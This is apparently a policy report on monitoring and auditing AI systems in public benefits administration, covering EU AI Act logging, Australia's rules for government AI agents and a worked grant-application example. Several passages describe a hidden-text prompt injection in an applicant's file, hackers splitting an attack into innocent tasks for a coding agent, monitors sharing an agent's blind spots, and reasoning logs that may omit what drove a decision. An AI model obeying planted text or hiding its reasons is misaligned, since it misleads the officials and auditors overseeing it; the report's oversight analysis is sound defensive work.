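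A benefits assistant could tell thousands of claimants the wrong deadline for appeals without losing any data or letting in an intruder. It would keep its FedRAMP certification, and its quarterly reports could truthfully list no incidents. Robodebt would probably have passed too, because averaging people's incomes didn't require a security breach. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that providers may now have as little as 15 minutes to report some security incidents. FedRAMP's incident rules set no deadline for reporting that a system has started treating people unfairly, because that is outside the program's scope. The agency is responsible for checking for unfair treatment, under OMB's monitoring duty if the system counts as high-impact AI.

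The two kinds of monitoring can still complement each other. A new model may count as an adaptive change under FedRAMP's rules, because the data stays in the same place, but as a significant modification under OMB's. An agency could rerun its accuracy tests whenever a FedRAMP notice arrives, but for adaptive changes it shouldn't wait, because the notice may come two weeks after the new model. Daily checks could detect a serious fault sooner, and the notice could then help the agency find the cause.

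## Logging and change rules in the EU AI Act

FedRAMP requires suppliers to announce changes to their cloud services, but it does not check whether those services treat people correctly. The European Union's AI Act covers both for systems it classes as high-risk. Before launch, the supplier must check that the system meets requirements for things such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. After launch, the supplier must monitor the system and repeat the check after any sufficiently large change. The supplier and the agency using the system must each keep the logs they control.

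The EU passed the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text with the changes marked. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act applies to software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt's fixed averaging formula.

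### Start dates and the position of existing systems

Suppliers and users of new benefits systems must comply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the EU first planned. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

| Benefits system | When the high-risk rules apply |
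|---|---|
| Enters service on or after 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| Already in service, and its design then changes significantly | From the change |
| Already in service, with no significant design change | By 2 August 2030 |

The articles on monitoring and incident reports have formally applied since August 2026, but they concern only high-risk systems. The rules that classify benefits systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the articles probably have no practical effect on benefits agencies yet.

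A system that an agency launches in November 2027 could therefore run for 33 months without meeting these requirements. The grace period also applies to the design rather than to each copy, so a supplier that puts one copy into service before the deadline can keep selling the same design to other authorities afterwards. Those authorities must also comply by August 2030.

Redesigning an older system ends its grace period, so suppliers have a reason to put off major improvements, much as slow FedRAMP approvals led companies to leave their government versions unchanged. Routine retraining may not count as a design change, however, so some systems could change their behaviour every month and still have until 2030 to comply.

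### What a benefits system has to log

Suppose a company supplies an agency with a system that reads applications for housing benefit, estimates what each applicant should receive and recommends a decision to a caseworker. The company hosts the system on its own servers, and the agency handles 1,000 claims a day.

The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the supplier monitor the system, and helping the agency monitor it. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

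There is no such list for benefits systems, so the supplier has to work out what the three purposes require. A useful log for the housing system would probably include these entries:

| Entry | What someone could do with it | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Claim number, date and time | Find the person affected | Company |
| Version of the model, instructions and thresholds | Link a group of errors to an update | Company |
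| Income and household details that the system received | Rerun the case | Company |
| Estimate and recommendation | Measure the error rate | Company, with a copy in the agency's case file |
| Caseworker's decision and reasons | See whether staff correct the system | Agency |

An AI agent's log would also have to show each tool that the agent used and what came back.

The caseworker's decision is the entry most easily left out of the log, because it may exist only in the agency's case-management software, which is not part of the high-risk system. The company could then log every recommendation correctly without anyone being able to match them with decisions. VA's saved chats would leave a similar gap.

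Suppliers and agencies must each keep the logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". In this example the supplier controls nearly all of them. If the agency moved the system to its own servers, the agency would have to keep them. A third company might run the language model that reads applicants' documents, and its records of the system's requests could fall outside both duties. The Act requires the supplier to have a written agreement with such a company on information and technical access, and that agreement could sensibly cover the company's logs.

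Providers and deployers must keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. If people often appeal against housing decisions a year later, an auditor could reasonably argue that six months is too short for the system's purpose.

### Monitoring and incident reports

The supplier must have a plan for monitoring the system after launch. Throughout the system's life, the supplier must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" performance data, including data from agencies, and use it to check that the system still meets the requirements. Where relevant, the supplier must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems.

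The 2026 amendments loosened this duty a little. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was originally supposed to set a mandatory template for the plan by February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template. If it takes until then, suppliers will have three months to use the template before the rules apply. The EU justified the change as giving suppliers more flexibility, but it will also make plans from different suppliers harder to compare.

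Like OMB in the United States, the EU sets no interval between checks. But a supplier must declare its system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so everyone has a figure to check against. If the housing company declares a 2% error rate and the agency finds 4% in its samples, the agency does not have to argue about what counts as failure.

The agency must also use those instructions to monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must inform the supplier and the national authority, and suspend use. A benefits agency may hesitate to suspend use, because its staff would then have to process 1,000 claims a day by hand.

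The supplier must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of the supplier or the agency becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful sex discrimination by the housing system would probably qualify, but miscalculated rent for thousands of random applicants might not, even though it could cost people far more money.

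In the delay model, these deadlines shorten the reporting lag to about two weeks, but they don't help when nobody has noticed the fault. An agency can also fail to recognise the information it already has, as DHS apparently did with Ms C's email about her Robodebt debt.

When investigating an incident, the supplier must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule helps auditors because an engineer trying to find the fault could otherwise accidentally destroy the best evidence.

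### When an update needs a fresh assessment

The check before launch is called a conformity assessment. For benefits systems, the supplier carries it out without an outside assessor. An agency that builds its own system counts as the supplier, so it assesses its own work.

The supplier must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Osborne Clarke's text defines this as a change after launch that the supplier did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under the Act, changes to the software or performance of a system that continues to learn after launch are not substantial if the supplier determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

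The exception exists because some systems would otherwise need a new assessment every few weeks. To use it, the housing company might state in its first assessment that it will retrain the system each month on recently decided claims and release a new version only if the error rate stays at or below 3%.

| Update | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining that stays within the 3% limit | No | The company planned it in the first assessment |
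| A new language model for reading documents, which the plan did not mention | Probably | It is likely to affect accuracy and make the documentation wrong |
| Using the estimates to choose which tenants must repay benefit | Yes | It gives the system a new purpose |

The new language model is the hardest case because the company cannot know whether it affects compliance before testing it. The US definition of a significant modification has the same problem. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether improvements affect compliance. A model that cuts the error rate from 2% to 1% changes the system's accuracy, but the system still meets the requirement.

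The change to debt recovery is clearer, but its consequences may surprise an agency. If the agency makes the change without the company, the agency legally becomes the supplier and takes on the supplier's duties, including the new assessment. The same happens if an agency uses a general-purpose chatbot to assess benefit claims. The chatbot's maker must then help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly prohibited customers from turning its product into a high-risk system. Many makers will presumably include that prohibition in their terms.

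The rule on modifications covers only changes to the system itself, so monitoring has to detect drift caused by new kinds of applicants or changes in other systems.

The instructions for use must list planned changes to the system, so an agency can read them before it buys the system. Two years later, an auditor can compare every update with that list.

The plan is a weak safeguard because the company writes it and no outside assessor reviews it before launch. A vague plan might allow "improved models as they become available", which could cover almost anything. Even a precise plan can let accuracy fall too far. If each monthly version may be up to 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the last, twelve declines could take accuracy from 98% to 95.6%, more than doubling the error rate without breaking the plan. At 1,000 claims a day, that means 24 more wrong decisions daily by the end of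 the year. A fixed limit, such as the 3% in the example, prevents this.

### Six months of logs and a yearly audit

The minimum retention period is too short for annual audits. If a company deletes logs after six months and an auditor arrives after twelve, the first six months of logs are gone.

In practice the auditor may find less than half, because designing the audit might take a European office three months, as it does GAO, while the company goes on deleting logs. Let *R* be the number of months for which the company keeps logs, *T* the length of the period under audit, and *G* the gap between the end of that period and the day the auditors secure the logs. The share that survives is

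(*R* − *G*)/*T*

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one. For six-month logs, a yearly audit and a three-month gap, that is only a quarter.

| Months of logs kept | Yearly audit, no gap | Yearly audit, three-month gap | Two-yearly audit, three-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 12 | 100% | 75% | 38% |
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 27 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Auditors can easily narrow the gap by requesting the logs in their first letter, or by asking the agency to have the company stop deleting them. This preserves the half of the logs that still exists when the letter arrives, but the rest can't be recovered.

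Deleting logs does the most damage to evidence of faults that have already ended. Suppose an update introduces a fault that starts at a random point in the year and lasts three months. With six-month logs and no gap, there is a 25% chance that all records of the fault have been deleted before the auditor arrives. There is another 25% chance that only records of its last part remain, so the auditor can see the errors but not the update that started them. A fault that causes 20 wrong decisions a day would cause about 1,800 in three months.

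The same problem arises when auditors miss a lasting fault. They may find it at the next yearly audit, but the logs from when it began will have been deleted months earlier, and the agency may be unable to say how many people the fault affected.

Under a six-month retention rule, Michigan's agency could have deleted the last logs of its automatic fraud findings by March 2016, a month before the Auditor General reported and while staff were still rechecking old cases. Much of that checking presumably relied on ordinary case files, which agencies tend to keep for longer. A case file can show that a decision was wrong, but usually not which version of the software made the recommendation, which an agency needs to know to find everyone else with the same problem.

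The Act requires a supplier to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system enters service, far longer than it requires logs to be kept. An auditor in the third year could therefore read in detail how the housing system was meant to work, but have only six months of logs showing how it actually worked.

Audit offices may also have trouble getting the logs that survive. Suppliers must give the authorities responsible for the Act access to logs on a reasoned request, but a national audit office is not automatically one of those authorities. It has to rely on its own legal powers, which may cover the agency but not logs held on the supplier's servers. The agency can solve this by writing a contract that requires the supplier to hand over logs on request and keep them for at least 15 months.

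### What regulators can see of an AI agent

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act suits conventional AI much better than agents. According to the paper, the Act assumes that people can define a system's limits when they deploy it, that the system's risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company or agency has a clear role. An agent that plans its own steps and adapts as it goes fits all three assumptions poorly.

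The opening example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to staff who asked for them and finished the month at a loss. Months later, with better models and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, the shop did much better in Anthropic's offices. But when the same system ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

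The sums were trivial, but the example supports the argument about assessments before launch. The second version would have looked fairly reliable in a test at Anthropic's offices, but its performance depended heavily on where it was working and how hard people tried to exploit it. Similarly, a benefits agent could do well in a trial with cooperative staff and then meet applicants who have learned which phrases get a claim approved.

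The Act mostly gives regulators documents: an assessment, a monitoring plan, and a report when someone recognises a serious incident. None of these would show that an agent had recently started opening the wrong applicants' files. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that intermittent oversight leaves regulators without the tools to oversee agents effectively and intervene in their actions when necessary. They propose shifting to monitoring by public institutions that can do both, but accept that this would take deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments struggle to provide.

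The Act requires logging throughout a system's lifetime and continuing monitoring by both the supplier and the agency, so it does not rely on periodic checks alone. The criticism is strongest about what regulators can see, because the results stay with the organisations that built or chose the system, which have mixed motives for reporting bad news. Many agents will also fall outside these duties, since Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent is not necessarily a high-risk system. An agent that only schedules appointments for a benefits office might not be, even if its mistakes caused people to miss interviews and lose money.

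A system could send the regulator or audit office a short alert whenever its version changed or its error rate passed the declared figure. Inspectors could then pull complete logs for a random sample of cases. This would be more realistic than a live feed of every step taken by every agent, which might go unread. Two US agencies could not show that they had read the regular reports from their cloud suppliers, and a live feed would be far larger. Inspectors could start with a small team, and most of the personal data would stay where it was.

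### The case for keeping less

The logs of a benefits system contain some of the most sensitive facts a government holds, such as people's income, illnesses and family breakdowns. EU data-protection law allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as the purpose for holding it requires, and the Act leaves that law in force. An agency would therefore find it hard to justify keeping all its logs for ten years in case an auditor wanted them.

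Keeping logs longer puts more data at risk. At 1,000 claims a day, a breach of the company's servers would expose about 180,000 records if logs are kept for six months and about 450,000 if they are kept for 15 months. Most of the extra records would be about people whose claims had been handled without problems.

Logs can also be used to monitor staff. The housing log would show how quickly each caseworker worked and how often each one rejected the system's recommendation. A manager could use it to find caseworkers who approve everything without reading it, which would be valuable, but could also use it to pressure those who disagree with the software. If caseworkers know their disagreements are recorded and expect to have to explain each one, they may stop disagreeing, which would weaken the human check.

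The Act offers workers some protection. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and member states may pass stronger laws for workers. An AI system that evaluates employees' performance is also high-risk. But these rules do not clearly stop a manager from opening the log in a spreadsheet and using it to evaluate employees.

Claimants have similar reasons to worry. An agency could search old logs for signs of fraud unrelated to the original claim, and an agent's log might list every record it opened about a family. But deletion can hurt claimants too. Someone who is wrongly refused in January and appeals in September may find that the agency still has its decision letter but has deleted the log that would have helped. Officials who would rather not revisit old mistakes can also use privacy to justify deleting the evidence.

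Text logs are small, which weakens the cost objection to storing them for longer. If each housing decision produced 50 kilobytes of text, a year's log would take up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. An agent that saved images of every screen might need hundreds of times more. The larger expense is the staff who secure the logs, answer people's requests to see their own data, and remove other people's details before releasing it. When the European Union postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, it gave the risk of higher costs as one reason, but it left the six-month minimum unchanged.

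An agency can delete most of its older logs and keep a random sample. The housing company could keep full logs for six months and a random 2% of them for 15 months. Over the extra nine months it would hold about 5,400 full records instead of 270,000. The sample would contain about 600 claims a month, with about 12 errors if the error rate was 2% and 24 if it had doubled. That would be enough for an auditor to notice most sudden changes overall, but not within minority groups, because a group that made up 2% of applicants would contribute only about 12 claims a month.

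The sample also wouldn't identify everyone harmed by a fault. To identify them all, the company could keep a much shorter record of every claim, with only the claim number, date, software version and recommendation. This would still be personal data, since the agency could match the numbers to names, but a thief would learn much less from it.

Bias testing is harder to reconcile with later audits. The amended Act could help agencies that lack the data for such tests, as DWP did, because it lets suppliers and agencies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects the people concerned, but it means a later auditor can't repeat the test and would have to rely on the supplier's own figures, unless someone independent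 had checked the calculation while the data still existed.

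## Australia's rules for AI agents in government

On 4 June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the federal government on IT, added rules for AI agents to its technical standard for AI. The *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* covers agents from design to shutdown. In it, the DTA asks agencies to monitor every agent continuously, which an audit office could not do for them through annual visits.

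### What agencies must do and what they should do

DTA's monitoring rule requires agencies to continuously monitor each agent and how it interacts with its environment (the data, software and constraints around it). Agencies should also have a "control tower", a central system that shows which agents are running, what they cost and whether they follow the rules.

| Subject | Agencies must | Agencies should |
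|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Continuously monitor each agent and its interactions | Run a control tower over all their agents |
| Human control | Make a person accountable for agents' decisions, and have people oversee the system | Add a layer that assigns tasks to agents and manages errors |
| Permissions | Set guardrails, with a separate identity for each agent | Limit each agent to the tools it needs, and keep approvals for high-impact tools |
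| Stopping | Build in fail-safes | Attach human reviews and escalation routes to decision points |
| Evaluation | Test agents' robustness and their use of tools and memory | No separate recommendation |
| Records | Make the system auditable from end to end | Log version details, and keep prompts, inputs and outputs |

The DTA suggests monitoring, among other things, drift from an agent's goals, misuse of tools, changes in permissions and the sequence of an agent's actions. It also suggests alerts for slow responses and heavy use of computing resources. Those alerts are the easiest to build, but they reveal little about whether an agent's decisions are right.

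DTA wants each agent to have access only to the information and tools its task requires, and to be unable to grant itself more. Giving each agent a separate identity also helps auditors. If six agents share a login, auditors can't tell from the log which one changed a record.

The fail-safes include alerts, automatic rollbacks and kill switches, which halt an agent at once. The DTA wants agencies to connect kill switches to their operational controls, because a letter already in an email queue may still be sent if only the model is shut down. A rollback can restore a database record but can't recall a letter someone has already opened.

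The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) tells agencies to check whether an agent picks the right tool and gives it the right details. One method is to run the agent on cases whose answers staff already know. The DTA expects periodic re-validation but doesn't set an interval or a pass mark. It also bars agencies from going beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed that their data and security suit the agent's level of autonomy.

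DTA proposes that the control tower should ensure each agent uses the best model available, judged on performance, cost and quality. This could make auditing harder. If the tower switched models automatically, two applications on the same morning could go through different models, and the tower would be making changes as well as supervising them.

### How binding the rules are

Australia's technical standard for government AI uses the word "must", but GovTech Review's *DTA releases new AI technical standard* reported that agencies were "encouraged" to begin applying it. The standard complements a separate, mandatory policy on the responsible use of AI. DTA (2025) applies the current version of that policy to federal departments and most agencies that are legally part of the government. Defence and the intelligence agencies are exempt, though they may adopt parts of it.

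The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) says agencies must satisfy the required criteria "to meet the standard", so an agency that ignored the addendum would fall below the standard without necessarily breaking any law. DTA calls the addendum best practice guidance but expects agencies that use AI agents to apply it.

Much of the detail in the main standard is in explanatory notes under each criterion, which are not mandatory unless DTA specifies otherwise. Kill switches appear in one of these notes. That note begins "This includes", while many others begin "This may include", so an auditor could argue that kill switches are compulsory and an agency could argue that they are not.

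The main standard covers AI for administrative decisions but excludes "automated decision-making" and software that repeats fixed clerical steps. The standard probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula either.

Auditors can still assess agencies against the addendum. DTA lists auditors among the bodies that review how far agencies have implemented the standard, and an agency that has publicly adopted the standard will struggle to explain why it has no monitoring results.

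There is little evidence of adoption. At a conference in September 2026, officials from the tax office and Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, said they were a long way from letting citizens' own agents deal with government systems. Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026) reported that Jonathon Thorpe of Services Australia thought internal uses would be easier in some ways, but he asked, "How do you deal with machine speed assurance?" iTnews' *ATO culture keeps a cap on agentic AI ambitions* described early preparation at the tax office, while iTnews' *How the Fair Work Commission safely deployed Agentic AI in weeks* reported a quick deployment at the national workplace tribunal. None of this shows that an agency has met the addendum's requirements.

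Some agencies were still working on more basic controls. In a January 2026 AI statement archived by ANU Cybernetics, the Department of Social Services listed its process for assessing AI uses as "in development", with a target of 1 December.

Poole (2026), a deputy chief executive of the DTA, told the chairs of agencies' audit committees in July that the national audit office had found the tax office's AI arrangements only partly effective. The tax office also had no way to measure whether its automation and AI strategy was working. Poole thought it was still ahead of most agencies, because its arrangements were mature enough to audit. She concluded that an agency can have a framework without having evidence that it works.

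### A grant application in five steps

DTA (2026) says one likely use of agents is collecting information for staff who approve service applications. A grants agency might go further and let an agent handle the whole application. Suppose the agency offers money to firms with fewer than 20 employees, and Harbour Joinery, an invented firm with 14, applies.

1. The agent reads the application file.
2. It queries a government business register to confirm the firm's size. Two firms have similar names, and the agent picks the wrong one, which has 45 employees.
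3. It requests a payroll document from the applicant. The document lists 14 people, so the agent concludes that it is incomplete.
4. It updates the grant record to "ineligible".
5. It sends a refusal letter.

The letter is polite, cites the right rule and agrees with the grant record, so an auditor who graded only the letters would pass it. An auditor can check a chatbot's answer to a single question against a reference, but here the agent made its mistake three steps before the letter, when it searched another agency's database. Most of its later steps were reasonable given the incorrect information it had.

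The auditor may not be able to repeat the case either, because the register could have changed since the search. The agent could also have changed, even without a model update, because some agents have a long-term memory of earlier tasks. Two identical applications might get different answers because of the cases the agent handled in between. DTA wants agencies to govern this memory and make it auditable.

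A series of acceptable steps can also add up to something harmful. Poole described an attack that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, in which state-sponsored hackers used one of the company's coding agents against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. The hackers posed to the agent as a legitimate security firm and split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks. An auditor who sampled single actions at random from the agent's log could easily have passed them all.

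### How small errors build up

Suppose each of the five steps is 99% reliable and that errors are independent. The chance that an application gets through without any error is

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

so about 4.9% of applications contain at least one. At 1,000 applications a day, that is 49, compared with 10 for a one-step system of the same reliability.

| Steps | Cases with an error if each step is 99% reliable | Cases with an error if each step is 99.9% reliable |
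|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 39% | 4.9% |

The 4.9% figure holds if each step has a 1% chance of going wrong when every earlier step went right. The steps need not be fully independent, because the figure stays the same however much a first mistake affects later steps. It is lower if the same difficult applications cause errors at every step. If the same 1% of applications go wrong at all five steps, only 1% contain an error.

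Some errors, such as a misspelled street name in the letter, don't affect the result. The agent may also detect and correct a mistake. The share of wrong decisions could therefore be well below 5%, but an agency would have to check real cases to measure it.

A fault in one step is hard to detect from the overall error rate. If a change in the register's layout makes the second step fail in 3% of cases instead of 1%, the share of applications with an error rises only from 4.9% to 6.8%. A CUSUM score that tracks only the second step would need roughly a quarter as many checked cases to detect the change as one that tracks whole applications. This supports DTA's rule that agencies monitor individual agents as well as the whole system, though using more scores also produces more false alarms.

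### What each log entry must hold

An auditor can reconstruct the refusal of Harbour Joinery's application only if every step has an entry with the application number and the time. The table shows what the entry for the register search should contain and ends with the approval of the letter.

| Item | In this case | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and settings in use | Which other applications went through the same version |
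| Instructions | The agency's standing instructions, any prompts the agent wrote for itself and any memory it used | Whether the instructions were wrong or the agent failed to follow them |
| Permissions | Access to read the register but not to edit it | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| Tool call | A search for "Harbour Joinery" without a business number | Whether the search could have identified the right firm |
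| Result | The record that came back, with its 45 employees | What information the agent had at that moment |
| Human approval | None for the search; for the letter, the official's name, the time and what was on the screen | Whether anyone had a real chance to spot the mistake |

With these details, an auditor could find the fault in minutes and then list every other application where the agent had searched by name alone.

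Agencies will probably find the approval hardest to record properly, because an entry such as "Approved, 10:42" looks the same whether the official compared the payroll document with the register or clicked through 40 letters in a row.

The log also needs to include the documents the agent read. If Harbour Joinery's payroll file had contained hidden text telling the agent to approve the grant, a list of actions would show only an authorised agent approving a grant within its powers. Poole warned that even clean logs can obscure risk when a trusted agent takes the actions.

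DTA's rules don't clearly guarantee such a log. *Statement 4* requires "end-to-end auditability", the ability to trace a system's decisions and processes. But it says only that logging may include the system version, who changed the system and on what authority. The same list allows for "enabling or disabling" the capture of inputs and outputs. *Statement 7* only recommends logging version details together with the AI's predictions and actions. An agency could claim to comply while keeping a log that left out most of the table, although it is hard to see how anyone could use that log to trace Harbour Joinery's refusal.

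DTA also wants agents to produce "auditable reasoning logs". The reasoning might read, "The register shows 45 employees, so the firm is too large", which would direct an auditor to the search. But the model also generates this text, and may leave out what influenced the decision. The tool call and its result are stronger evidence because ordinary software can record them without relying on the model's account.

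DTA tells agencies retiring an agent to make sure its logs are "properly removed or repurposed", which an official might read as permission to delete them. DTA's *Statement 41* requires agencies to keep compliance records for future audits and inquiries, so it is safer to copy the logs elsewhere before removing the agent. Auditors can't use logs that were deleted before the audit, which is also a risk under the EU's six-month minimum.

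### The limits of human review

The DTA lets agencies choose between two forms of human oversight. With a human in the loop, the agent waits for a person to approve its actions. With a human on the loop, it runs by itself while people watch and intervene if necessary.

A thousand applications a day create 5,000 steps. At two minutes each, approving every step would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 full-time staff. Approving only the letters would take four. But if a letter agrees with the grant record, an official who has two minutes to read it has little reason to open the register.

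The agent can update the record and send the letter within seconds, so by the time someone on the loop notices a mistake, intervening will mostly help later applicants.

The DTA suggests enabling people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions, which the agency could do by having staff approve all refusals. If the agent refused 300 applications a day, about six staff could spend ten minutes on each, enough time to check the register. However, staff would not check approvals, and firms that wrongly received grants would be unlikely to complain.

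Even that may be too much for some agencies. Rudolf Rojas, the US Agriculture Department official who called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts, would still give agents only "minimal privileges", according to Will. He would let them work without a person only where an agency had strong risk management and well-protected networks, which he thought his department could monitor continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop and argued that someone who gives a child a gun is still responsible for the consequences.

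Rojas gave no staffing figures, and as a security lead he may have been thinking more of network tools than of decisions about people. His safeguards limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make its decisions correct. An agent with minimal privileges could still have refused Harbour Joinery's application, because refusing applications was part of its job.

Public promises of human oversight often don't specify how much checking will take place. Australia's industry department says it does not use AI for decisions affecting people "without human oversight" (APS AI Tracker, *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*). That could mean an official reads every file or only looks at a dashboard occasionally.

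### Oversight that waits for an event

Continuous monitoring also requires the offices responsible for oversight to stay involved after launch. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) reports that this rarely happened, based on interviews with six German officials, each from a different agency. Separate units handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and could veto projects. Project teams consulted them about changes, such as a new project, a new kind of data or a new feature. After giving approval, the units generally did little further checking.

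Under this arrangement, a data-protection officer might review the grants agent before launch and again when the agency connected another database, but a supplier's update to the model might not trigger a review. Treating every action the agent takes as an event that triggers a review would not work either, because the compliance units would receive thousands of notices a day.

Some of the officials described the relationship between project teams and compliance units as adversarial, and some teams had cut back their plans before showing them to the reviewers. Staff who do this may also be slow to tell the reviewers when an agent behaves oddly. Officials reported better results when projects included compliance experts in a joint steering team.

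Schmitz and colleagues argue that much of the oversight should move to the departments that use the agents, with some central control remaining. The advantage is that a grants officer knows what a bad grant decision looks like. But the officials also said that staff outside digital units tended to have heavy workloads and limited digital skills, and that these staff saw supervising imperfect tools as a burden. Giving them the oversight could leave an agency with the same shortage of time that Rojas described.

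Six interviews are too few to show how common these practices are, even in Germany. The researchers recruited everyone through a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated, so the officials were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Most of their experience was with ordinary digital projects, and the researchers predicted how the officials' agencies would cope with agents without observing it. Schmitz and colleagues caution against applying the results directly to other countries. But the problem of separate units also occurs outside Germany, since VA launched its chat tools without involving its patient safety centre.

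Officials in other governments share the broader concern. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a working group on AI agents in government. In *Governing with agentic AI*, a statement published on 25 September 2026, the group's members wrote that capabilities were developing faster than the arrangements needed to govern them. They were giving their own views, not the OECD's official position, and offered no measurements, so the statement is best read as an admission from people trying to do this work.

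### Using AI to watch agents

If people can't read 5,000 steps a day, another AI system could read them. DTA's addendum suggests related measures, including that agents evaluate their output in "a secondary reasoning stage" and that a control tower could automate responses to incidents. In the grants agency, a monitoring model could read each log entry as it arrived, compare the register's record with the application, and hold the letter if the two seemed to describe different firms.

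Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that conventional monitoring will work on agents that make decisions people can't interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. Monitoring the agents with another AI model would help with speed and scale, but it would not make their decisions easier to interpret, and the agency would have to supervise the monitoring model as well.

The monitor may also share the agent's faults. If both use the same model, the monitor might accept the match between the two firms for the same reason the agent did. This risk is especially high when an agent reviews its own work. Hidden text in an applicant's document could also mislead both systems.

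A simple calculation shows how much shared faults matter. Let *s* be the share of the 49 faulty applications that every monitor misses because it has the same weakness as the agent. Suppose each monitor catches 90% of the rest, and that the monitors miss these independently. With *n* monitors, the number of faulty applications that get through each day is

49 × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.1ⁿ]

| Share of faults that all monitors miss | Missed per day with one monitor | Missed per day with two monitors |
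|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| 30% | 18 | 15 |

At 30%, adding a second monitor barely helps, and a hundred more would still leave about 15 errors a day. A model from another supplier might have different weaknesses, but models trained on similar data may share some weaknesses.

Ordinary code can catch some of these errors. A rule that blocks the letter unless the business number in the application matches the one in the register would have prevented the Harbour Joinery error, however similar the two names were. DTA's list of fail-safes includes "redundant checks", and this one takes little computing power, though such checks catch only mistakes that somebody has anticipated.

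To find the faulty applications that the monitor misses, people need to review a random sample that includes applications it has passed. With one monitor and 30% shared faults, about 1.9% of the passed applications would be faulty. Staff who thoroughly checked 20 of these a day would find a faulty one roughly every three days, and each could reveal a type of error that the monitor can't detect.

The agency could also insert test applications with known errors and count how many the monitor catches. An audit office would be well placed to write them, because the agency's own team could tune the monitor to pass tests it had written itself.

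## South Africa's real-time audits of pandemic relief

An audit office that planted test applications in an agency's system would be auditing while officials were still making decisions. In 2020, South Africa's audit office audited emergency Covid-19 relief while the government was paying it out.

The relief programmes relied on application forms, fixed payment rules and checks against government databases, and none was an AI system. The case concerns whether an independent auditor can find faults early enough to limit them and remain independent afterwards.

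### An audit that began within weeks

President Cyril Ramaphosa announced a R500 billion relief package in April 2020. The audit office began planning in May and started most of its fieldwork in June. In a press release, the Auditor-General of South Africa (2020) said that Ramaphosa had requested the audit, which covered 16 programmes and R147.4 billion. The office's *First special report on the financial management of government's Covid-19 initiatives* mentions only his support. The office has its own constitutional mandate and chose the programmes based on their importance and the risk of mismanagement, although working at the request of the head of government may make it seem to be working for him.

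The auditors first urged officials to set up checks to prevent fraud and error, such as comparing applicants across government databases. They then tested payments, purchases and deliveries while the programmes ran, and told the responsible officials about problems without waiting for a final report.

Parliament and the public learned the results later, through special reports. The first came out on 2 September 2020, 50 days after the last relief-grant payments it covered. The Auditor-General of South Africa's *Second special report on the financial management of government's Covid-19 initiatives* came out on 9 December (SAnews, *Improvements, concerns noted in COVID-19 audit*, 2020), 100 days after its checks on the grant ended on 31 August. By comparison, the early memorandum on Veterans Affairs' chat tools came out 36 days after the last interview.

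So the audits were "real-time" only for officials. In the delay model, if an auditor runs monthly checks, misses nothing and tells officials within a week, officials learn of a problem after about three weeks on average. If everyone else waits 50 days for a report, they learn of it after about two months on average, still far sooner than the 10 months for a yearly audit.

The third report was slower. The Western Cape Provincial Parliament's *Announcements, Tablings and Committee Reports* (2021) records that it arrived on 5 July 2021, the same day as the ordinary municipal audit results for 2019-20.

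### What the databases revealed

One of the largest programmes paid R350 a month, about $20 at the time, to unemployed adults with no other income. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checked applicants against tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records. The auditors compared identity numbers with at least 14 databases, including government payrolls, pensions, prison records and other relief schemes.

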